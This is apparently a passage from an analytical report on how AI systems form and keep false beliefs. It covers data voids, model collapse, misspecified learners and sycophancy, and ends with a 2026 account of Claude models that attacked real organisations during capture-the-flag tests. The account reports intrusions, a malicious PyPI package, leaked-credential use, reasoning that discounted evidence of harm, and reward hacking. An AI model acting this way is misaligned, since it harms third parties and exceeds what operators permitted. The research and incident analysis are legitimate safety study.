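| Taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| About very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| About well-known claims that the press has debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues found that only four of the 34 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. They conclude that the main problem is data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for including in its 33% figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. If it did include them, that figure is too high. But the 416 answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study come from just 13 questions, too few to give a reliable general rate, and the chatbots they tested are now well out of date.

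The two explanations are compatible. An article in Lawfare describes how a story that has saturated fringe sites can exploit a data void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately rather than targeting gaps. That is evidence against a precisely targeted campaign, but a network that publishes millions of articles will be almost the only source on some subjects whether or not it targets them.

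Neither study shows that the falsehoods entered the models' weights, because all the chatbots in the smaller study were connected to web search, and a citation shows only that a search found the page. Whether they did matters for safety because developers can block a website from searches in a day, but removing something a model has learned is much harder. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering out the network's sites and other sites under European Union sanctions before training, which works only for sites already identified. Both chatbot studies tested the chatbots' answers rather than their actions.

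### Text written by other models

Models now also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The rare parts of the original data disappeared first, and later models drifted further from that data, a process the researchers called model collapse.

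Rare events can disappear from the data even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose a log of 1,000 visits to the maintenance room includes three with a person inside. A model that reproduces those frequencies and writes 1,000 new entries has a chance of $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, of writing none with a person. If each new model learns only from the previous model's 1,000 entries, the chance that people have vanished from the log reaches about 60% by the tenth round, and once they have vanished they can't return. This matters for safety because many safeguards exist to handle rare events, which are far more likely than common ones to vanish this way.

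Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objected that developers don't throw away their old data. When they added each round's synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing that data, the models in their experiments did not collapse. They also proved that for a simple linear model trained this way, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. In the example, the three original records would stay in the log.

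This is a good but incomplete answer to the most alarming version of the claim. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues analysed theoretical models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving results. Keeping the old data also doesn't help with events after machine-written text became common, because there may be no clean record of them. The research concerns how well models predict or write, and does not show a system acting unsafely because of collapse.

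### Text about AI and the people who use it

Some training text describes AI systems themselves, often as deceptive or hungry for power. A language model that has learned this description might behave accordingly when instructed to answer as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their training text about AI. Each answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model's own aims.

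For some of the questions, the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations. They generated none for the rest, to see whether any effect would spread. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
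| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. Those about good behaviour had a large effect that spread to unrelated questions, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not spread. The second row provides the best evidence that ordinary web text does harm. However, the filter removed about 9% of the main training data and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents, so some of the improvement might come from that change.

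Part of the difference remained after further training to turn the models into assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version with extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. However, the version with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so training on examples of bad AI does not always make a model behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

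Tice and colleagues tested only which of two written options a model selected, not realistic action, because their models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools. They also trained each version only once.

Distortions may also come from how training text describes people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on matched sets of about 12,000 synthetic documents. The sets covered the same everyday uses of AI chatbots but gave the users different main motives. A model that had learned that users mostly want to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other trained models. Stated beliefs shifted even when the documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text.

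The training also changed what the models did in simulations. In one, five agents shared a resource that could run out. When one agent had the "exploitation" training and the other four had none, all 15 groups exhausted the resource before the 12-month simulation ended, and in the first month of every run, that agent privately planned to mislead the others. When the one trained agent had been trained on helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups made the resource last all 12 months.

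It is less clear that a false belief caused the harm. Kumar and colleagues also used a trust game, in which a player has $10 and decides how much to send to someone else, who receives three times that sum and may return some of it. Both kinds of model saw a record of an AI user who had treated ten earlier players generously, and both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the models trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while those trained on exploitative users sent $3.70. Since the forecasts were nearly the same, they can't explain the difference. The documents may have taught the second group to behave like exploiters as well as to expect them. Those models did score higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits, so the earlier problem of telling a false belief from a bad goal arises here too.

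### Training environments

Designers often train agents in practice environments, where mistakes do little harm. A practice environment is a sample of the world, usually a simplified one. The agent that hoarded shields in the experiment by Shah and colleagues had trained only on short episodes, in which it rarely saw the environment after the monsters were gone.

More realistic graphics don't necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics-based simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data covering the right cases. A learned simulator can produce convincing images that get cause and effect wrong. An agent trained on the simulator's predictions can keep the simulator's errors after it stops using the simulator. If the designers test the agent in the same simulator, the test may repeat the errors instead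 of exposing them.

Practice environments also differ from deployment in that nothing in them has real consequences. Suppose training leads an agent to expect that one task in 1,000 affects real people, when in deployment one in ten does. The agent then finds a customer's working phone number, which is 20 times as likely to appear in a real system as in an exercise. It puts the chance that the system is real at 2%, but would have put it at 69% if it had started from the correct rate. Better reasoning about the evidence would not help, because the agent already interprets the phone number correctly. These numbers are invented, but the attacks by Claude models in 2026 make it important to know whether real training has a similar effect.

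Flaws in a training task can also affect how a model behaves outside that task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to exploit such flaws, a form of specification gaming known as reward hacking. As they learned to do this, they scored worse on tests of misalignment, which did not happen in training runs where the models never discovered the exploits. Prompts that presented the exploits as acceptable largely prevented this decline. Teaching the model the same idea beforehand through documents did not, even though the model later affirmed it under adversarial questioning. A model can therefore affirm a belief that does not affect how it generalises in the way one would expect.

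### Faulty sensors and false statements by operators

A well-trained system can still receive false information about its current situation. Suppose the maintenance machine correctly starts from a 5% chance that someone is in the room. Its motion detector should fire in 90% of occupied rooms and 5% of empty ones, but it has stopped working. The machine takes the lack of a signal as evidence that the room is empty, lowers its estimate to 0.55%, and starts work, even though the true chance is still 5%.

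Allowing for the fault would change the decision. If the machine assigned a 10% probability to the detector being dead, silence would lower its estimate that the room was occupied only to 1.04%, just high enough to make it wait. After 50 silent visits, it would put the probability of a dead detector at about 93%, because a working one should have fired four or five times. A machine that assumes its detector always works would treat each of those silences as evidence that the room was empty.

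Sensors can also drift or give late or conflicting readings, and an attacker can tamper with them. Wang and colleagues warn that a defence that works against random faults may not work against an attacker who adapts to it.

False statements by operators can do more damage than a dead sensor, because a system may weight them so heavily that it discounts working sensors. Suppose an operator tells the machine that the room is empty, and the machine assumes that operators are right 99% of the time. Its estimate of the probability that someone is in the room falls from 5% to 0.05%. If a working detector then fires, the estimate rises only to 0.95%, which is still below the threshold of 10/1,010 (about 0.99%). The machine therefore starts work while its detector is signalling that someone is there.

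A system also often can't easily check what an operator tells it, such as whether a network is isolated. The Claude models that attacked real organisations in 2026 had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. The attacks caused real harm, but it is harder to establish how much the false statement contributed to it.

Telling a model the truth doesn't reliably correct what it learned from false training data. After Kumar and colleagues told their models that they had been trained on false information, the models' estimates of what users want still differed depending on which documents they had learned from.

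### Hypotheses that contain other agents

Another source of distortion is purely theoretical. Hibbard's agent gave each program $q$ a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length, and the universal distribution extends this weighting to every possible program. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a 2016 argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that this distribution is "malign".

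In this argument, some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent agents might develop in some of those universes. The agents could work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal distribution to make important decisions, which would give them a reason to influence its predictions. They could do this by making their universe output an accurate copy of that person's observations, so that the program describing their universe would look like a good explanation of the data. At an important moment, they could then switch to a false prediction that served their own aims.

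More data would not expose such a program before the switch. If it is $k$ bits longer than the honest explanation, and both have predicted every observation correctly so far, the odds in its favour remain

$$2^{-k}:1$$

If the manipulated program is 10 bits longer than the honest one, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it, and if it is 10 bits shorter, they are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The argument therefore depends on which program is shorter, and nobody knows how to calculate either length. The honest program has to specify the laws of physics and the exact place in the world where the observations are made. The manipulated program has to specify laws that produce the agents, as well as the place where their output appears, but the agents themselves find the observer.

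This argument faces several objections. No computer can calculate the universal distribution, and a practical learner could not run programs that simulate entire universes. A distribution that also penalised long running times would give such programs much less weight. The agents would have to reproduce a stranger's observations exactly and identify which predictions matter, possibly while competing with agents who wanted different results. According to the literature review itself, it is unclear how far the problem would affect any practical system. The review compares the problem to aggressive memes, which are ideas that spread at the expense of the people who hold them.

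These objections are strong for present systems, because a neural network trained on text differs greatly from the universal distribution. They are weaker for idealised designs that keep every hypothesis the data have not ruled out, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, whose safety depends on considering unlikely models. A manipulated hypothesis would also be hard to recognise in any system, since it would make the same predictions as an unmanipulated one until the agents behind it had something to gain from a different prediction.

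## Why would a capable learner keep a false belief?

A system that picks up a false belief from its training data or an operator's mistake usually keeps receiving information, and the false belief worsens its results. The maintenance machine loses an average of 40.5 points per visit because it relies on its night logs. Anything that improves its results should also tend to correct its estimate, so a system capable enough to be dangerous might seem unlikely to stay badly wrong for long.

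### The case for self-correction

This argument is strongest for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. After each observation, it multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. Berk (1966) cites the standard result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that if the truth is among the hypotheses, the learner's probability eventually concentrates on it. This can happen fast. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that a model watching an expert soon predicts the expert's actions well, even if it doesn't know at first what task the expert is performing.

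Suppose the maintenance machine considers occupancy rates of 0.1% and 5%, starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 0.1%, and can see on every visit whether anyone is inside. Each visit then provides on average 0.21 bits of evidence for the true rate of 5%, which is the KL divergence calculated earlier. Odds of 99 to 1 equal 6.6 bits, so on average the evidence outweighs the prior after about 31 visits.

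This is a good reason to expect capable systems to be right about things they observe often, provided that their mistakes do little harm. But this machine eventually corrects its belief only after hurting someone, because an empty room barely changes the odds of the 5% hypothesis, while an occupied one multiplies them by 50. If someone is inside on the first visit, the hypothesis's probability jumps from 1% to about 34%, which is enough to make the machine wait on the next visit. Even then, it would start working again after 17 empty rooms in a row.

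The argument also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, that its actions lead to informative observations, and that it knows what counts as evidence. Any of these assumptions can be false for a capable learner.

### When no hypothesis is true

Berk studied learners whose hypotheses are all false. As these learners see more data, they put more of their probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, even though these are still false.

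The hypothesis closest to the truth may be a dangerous one. Suppose the machine can consider only occupancy rates of 0.5% and 30%, when the true rate is 5%. The 0.5% rate diverges from the truth by 0.10 bits and the 30% rate by 0.29 bits, so after 100 visits the evidence typically favours 0.5% by about 400,000 to 1. Since 0.5% is below the threshold of just under 1%, the machine keeps working in occupied rooms, whereas the 30% hypothesis would have kept everyone safe.

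A learner's beliefs may also never settle. Berk's result allows several hypotheses to be equally close to the truth, and he gives an example in which the learner's probability never converges. In a simple case, an event happens half the time, but the learner considers only two possible rates, 25% and 75%. Each observation multiplies the odds by three in favor of one rate or the other, so the learner will at times be almost certain of each.

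A more flexible learner may still keep a false belief. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where probability again gathers near the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Bervoets, Faure and Renou describe a way in which a single learner in this situation may do better by departing from strict Bayesian updating.

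It is unclear how much of this applies to a large neural network, which is not a Bayesian learner and can represent far more than two occupancy rates. Such a network probably keeps false beliefs more often because its data never led it to the truth than because it cannot represent the truth.

### When actions decide what the learner sees

A learner whose hypotheses include the truth can still stay wrong if its own choices prevent it from seeing the evidence. Suppose a security system decides whether to send a guard to check each alarm. A check costs $1 and ignoring a real break-in costs $50, so checking is worthwhile if more than 2% of alarms are real. The true figure is 10%, but the system believes it is 1%, so it ignores every alarm and loses an average of $5 each time. If nobody reports the break-ins to the system, it will never learn of them. Its belief is self-confirming, because acting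 on it never produces evidence against it.

The remedy is to experiment. Checking one alarm in 20 at random would turn up a real break-in about once every 200 alarms. But a learner that expects no benefit from experiments has no reason to run them, and in some settings the experiment itself is dangerous.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined this problem with Berk's. Their framework covers games with several players, but for a single learner it needs only two conditions. Let $\sigma(x)$ be how often the learner takes action $x$, let $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ be the true distribution of results, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ be what hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. The misfit of a hypothesis is

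$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D_{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to some belief that assigns probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest misfit given $\sigma$. Actions that the learner never takes have zero weight in the misfit sum, so a hypothesis can be entirely wrong about them without increasing its misfit.

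Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. They also show that the learner behaves as if it knew the truth when two conditions hold: the truth is among its hypotheses, and the data always single out one prediction for every action, including those not taken. Without the second condition, the learner can get stuck with a false belief, like the security system.

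False hypotheses can cause trouble even when a learner regularly tries every action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story told by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, then watches the student perform again. Both performances depend only on chance, so an unusually good one tends to precede a worse one whatever the instructor does. The instructor's model omits this tendency, so the instructor attributes any change to the praise or criticism.

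The instructor also loses reputation by criticising a good performance or praising a bad one, in proportion to how good or bad it was. If that loss is 1.81 per standard deviation, then in equilibrium the instructor criticises everyone who scores less than one standard deviation above average, which is 84% of students instead of the correct 50%. In the instructor's records, students improve by an average of 0.29 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by 1.53 after praise. These records are accurate, and they will keep supporting the false belief as long as the instructor acts on it. Adding one parameter, for how far a first performance predicts the second, would let the instructor learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

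A learner may also have no single action to settle on. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and would sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one. The seller assumes demand falls along a straight line but considers only lines that are too low or not steep enough to match both figures. Always charging 2 produces data that make 10 look better, and the reverse happens when the seller always charges 10. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one of every 36 sales periods and earns 20 instead of 68 in that period. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) covers the general case in which a learner's actions may never converge.

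### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A language model is a sequence model, which predicts what comes next from what came before. When it acts, its own earlier output becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Ortega and colleagues showed how this can create a false belief without any evidence for it.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. But when the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. It then treats its choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is still one half.

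The error lies in what the model learns from an action $a$. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, such as the prize's location, and let $o$ be what the model sees after acting. If the expert chose the action, the right calculation is

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

If the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the middle factor has to go, because the choice shows nothing about $\theta$:

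$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation $do(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, something the model did and not something it observed.

Contrary evidence may be too weak to correct a false belief. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own choices as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the model's odds that the machine is the best one by six. Losing divides those odds by three, so playing a machine and losing still doubles them. The paper shows only three 20-round runs for each type of model, which illustrate the effect but don't establish how often it occurs. In two of the three runs where the model treated its choices as the expert's, it settled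 mostly on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

For a language model, the hidden fact could be what a user wants or what kind of system the model is connected to. An agent might write that a server is probably a test copy, then later reason from that guess as if a knowledgeable person had written it. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model later learns from text that includes its own output, this training will confirm its biases.

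According to the paper, the effect should be negligible when observations clearly reveal the hidden fact. An agent that guesses wrongly about a server should recover if it then sees unambiguous proof, but may not if it sees only ambiguous signs. The paper's remedy is to train the model on situations that its own choices have led to, with an expert showing what they would have done there. Recordings of experts can't provide this on their own, however many there are, because they leave out the hidden fact that guided each expert, and without it nobody can work out what that expert would have done after a different choice. Developers now train many models on the models' own attempts at tasks, which may weaken the effect, but the paper did not test this.

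### A model of sycophancy as a trap

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Esponda and Pouzo's framework to language models and argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception can be stable results of learning with a false model of the world. They call an agent's model misspecified if, for at least one action, every hypothesis available to the agent diverges from the truth. They call an action rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which each action is the best response to some belief that the agent could learn by acting within that set. Rationalizable actions include both those an agent settles into and those it keeps switching between. They define an AI system as safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable.

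In their model of sycophancy, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or gives an honest correction, and wants approval. Let $p_S$ be the true chance of approval for a sycophantic answer and $p_H$ the true chance for an honest one. The agent wrongly assumes that the two chances add up to 1, so it uses a single number $\theta$ for sycophancy and $1-\theta$ for honesty. If it gives sycophantic answers a fraction $\pi$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

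$$\theta^*=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

The agent is sycophantic if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and honest if it is below. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only rationalizable action if and only if $p_H>0.5>p_S$. An agent that knows both chances and does not make the false assumption is honest whenever $p_H>p_S$.

| Approval for sycophancy | Approval for honesty | Agent that knows both chances | Agent that assumes they add up to 1 |
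|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest or sycophantic, depending on its history |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

Suppose that honest answers win approval 80% of the time and sycophantic ones 60%. An agent that has always been honest learns $\theta^*=0.2$ and stays honest. One that has always been sycophantic learns $\theta^*=0.6$, infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and stays sycophantic. An agent tends toward honesty if fewer than 75% of its past answers were sycophantic, so honesty is likely from most starting points but not guaranteed.

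The sycophantic agent keeps its false belief even if it gives honest answers a tenth of the time, because $\theta^*$ is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is still above 0.5. The agent's own records show that honesty works better, but its model can't represent the fact that both kinds of answer usually win approval.

The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the chances add up to 1, which also produces the figure of 0.5. An agent with a separate number for each kind of answer would learn from the same records to be honest. Xu and colleagues present their assumption as a simplified version of how language models confuse agreement with correctness. Language models may well confuse the two, but that is a much weaker limitation than being unable to represent them separately.

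### What the experiments on six model families show

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models: two versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each model made 50 choices in a row, and its prompt listed its last 10 choices and their results. The researchers did not retrain the models, so any learning took place within the context.

In the sycophancy experiment, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. It then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers instructed it to maximise user satisfaction and to check the history for what had earned a reward. They tested 100 combinations of the chances of reward for agreeing and for correcting, running each 10 times.

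The results broadly matched the theory. When only one of honesty and sycophancy usually earned a reward, models almost always chose it. When both usually earned one, results varied widely between runs, and when neither did, models switched most often. But a much simpler rule, repeating an answer that scored 1 and changing after a 0, would also produce frequent switching when rewards are rare. A learner that rarely tried honesty could also get stuck on sycophancy without any false assumption about how the two rewards are related. The experiment shows that these models did not reliably find the better answer, but it doesn't show that the proposed misspecification was the reason.

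The other experiment was a security game in which a model could report a weakness for a certain 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 if undetected and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=45\%$$

According to the theory, an agent that can't believe its risk of being caught is above 10% will exploit the weakness forever, because even constant failure raises its estimate only to 10%. An agent that can't believe the risk is below 90% will never try. When the researchers used instructions to create these agents, the overconfident one exploited the weakness almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught, and the pessimistic one almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third agent, told to base its estimate on experience but keep it between 10% and 60%, exploited the weakness less as the risk rose,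 though often still more than it should have.

From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that safety is "a discrete phase determined by the agent's epistemic priors" and not a continuous function of reward. The experiments don't support such a strong claim. Xu and colleagues instructed the overconfident agent to act as a hacker that rarely updates its estimate, even after failures, and the pessimistic agent to act as a cautious researcher whose highest priority was safety, which is a goal and not a belief. The models may simply have followed these instructions. That still matters, since it shows that instructions can override a run of contrary results, but it is little evidence of whether beliefs acquired in training would do the same.

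The security game also doesn't compare the effect of instructions with that of rewards, because it varied the instructions but kept the payoffs fixed. The sycophancy experiment did the reverse, and behaviour followed the rewards. Payoffs are also important in the theory. If the penalty for being caught were 1,000 points instead of 100, exploiting would be worthwhile only when the risk of being caught was below about 8%. Repeated failure would raise the overconfident agent's estimate of that risk to 10%, and it would stop, although it could start again if its estimate fell back to near zero.

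Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems that can't form the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This would work in their game, where only one action is dangerous. But a built-in exaggeration of risk is also a distortion, and its effects depend on the decision. An agent that always overestimates the danger of acting may fail to shut a valve that is about to burst.

### A belief that predicts the evidence against it

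Some false beliefs last even though the learner considers the truth, sees relevant evidence and reads it correctly. One example is the false belief that a realistic setting is simulated. Real-looking names, working logins and plausible records are each only slightly more probable in a real system than in a good simulation, so each is weak evidence against this belief.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, and that each independent observation is $r$ times as probable if they are real. After $n$ observations, the odds in favour of a simulation are

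$$\frac{99}{r^n}$$

The table shows how many observations the agent needs before the odds that it is in a simulation fall below 10 to 1, and how many it needs to reach even odds. Below 10 to 1, it should refrain from an action worth 10 in a simulation and −100 in reality.

| How strongly each observation favours reality | Observations to reach even odds | Observations before it should refrain |
|---|---|---|
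| 1.2 to 1 | 26 | 13 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 to 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

The more realistic the agent expects simulations to be, the closer $r$ comes to 1 and the more evidence it needs. If $r$ is exactly 1, no amount of evidence is enough. The observations also have to be independent, and a thousand customer records from one database are not, because anyone who built a convincing fake database would have filled it with convincing records.

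Slow updating is not a mistake in itself. If 99 out of 100 such settings are simulated, the agent is right to start from those odds. But it can have enough reason to hold back even while it believes its surroundings are probably simulated. If the action would cause a loss of 1,000 in reality, as hurting someone does in the maintenance machine example, a 1% chance that the setting is real is just above the threshold, and the agent should refrain before making any observations.

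An agent can also keep a false belief because it misreads the evidence. Suppose each observation favours reality by 1.2 to 1, but the agent treats it as favouring a simulation by 1.1 to 1, perhaps because it explains away every realistic detail as good design. After 26 observations, when the odds should be about even, the agent would put them at nearly 1,200 to 1 in favour of a simulation. An observer who sees only that the agent carried on can't tell whether it misread the evidence or had a high but honest prior. This distinction matters for judging how Claude models read the evidence in 2026.

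## What happened when Claude models treated the real internet as a simulation?

In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

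### The four incidents

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers seven runs, each of which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
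| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user records | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's server stopped responding (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | Simulated | The session timed out |
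| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned machines near its target and broke into another organisation's system | Simulated, or set up for other contestants | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to finish the exercise. The version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times during the run, but the command for doing so didn't work. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions attacking the right machine without finding the flag.

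Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, tried to hide what they were doing, or worked with other agents.

### A change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic knew of only three of the incidents and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, where the harness is the software that runs the test. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. On this account, the models' goals were acceptable, but an operator's false statement had distorted their world model. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, and took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better.

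By September, Anthropic no longer treated the models' written reasoning as proof of what they had believed. It attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively to favour what they were already doing, and to recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Although this changed its explanation of why the models attacked real systems, Anthropic still thinks that none of the attacks would have happened if the test machines had been offline.

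For the new diagnosis, Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, often with edited evidence, a method called resampling. It also interrupted the models with questions and examined their internal activity. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. Two METR publications from late 2026 cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. In November, METR reported on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own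 development?* describes as separate from the investigation of the attacks. The experiments described here on the four incidents are therefore Anthropic's own.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. According to Anthropic's July report, it then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that had issued the security certificates, and it took the 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. These mistakes seem to result from out-of-date training text. Mythos 5 never revisited its conclusion, and when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

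Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system by showing each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions (three cases). It treated the results as simulated in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

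This gap shows that the context affected how Mythos 5 read the evidence, but bias may not explain all of the effect. The copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result was real. As the earlier calculation showed, an agent with good reason to expect a realistic simulation can justifiably discount each sign of reality, but its confidence that it is in a simulation should fall as independent signs accumulate.

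Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, only about 15% did. When the transcript grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part, a step called compaction. After the first compaction, the share fell to nearly zero, and it was still near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after a second compaction, then settled around 30%.

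This pattern is good evidence of a fault in reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model had a motive for its mistake. Ortega and colleagues described how a model can treat its own earlier guesses as evidence, and by action 250 the transcript contained many statements by Mythos 5 that the internet was simulated. The jump after the second compaction would fit this explanation if the new summary happened to leave out some of those statements.

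Other results do suggest a motive. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. It also acknowledged harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%). Anthropic considers both effects small.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% after a challenge that contained no new evidence. Even the lower figure isn't reassuring, since a 1% chance of hurting someone was enough to make waiting the better choice for the maintenance machine.

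### Testing whether the truth would have stopped it

If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against the belief should have prevented it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the transcript from action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers edited the results before each point to look more real or more simulated, for example by changing the certificate information, and then let the model continue for five turns.

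At action 67, the model wrote in about 11% of replays that its target might be real. Stronger signs of reality raised that share to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whether the signs pointed to reality, to a simulation or to neither. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, and neither kind of sign had a significant effect. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was going ahead regardless.

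The model's beliefs may still have influenced its actions, since it could write that a target might be real while thinking this very unlikely. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of answers after the realistic edits and 10% after none, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The edits may therefore have changed the model's wording much more than its estimate of how likely the target was to be real.

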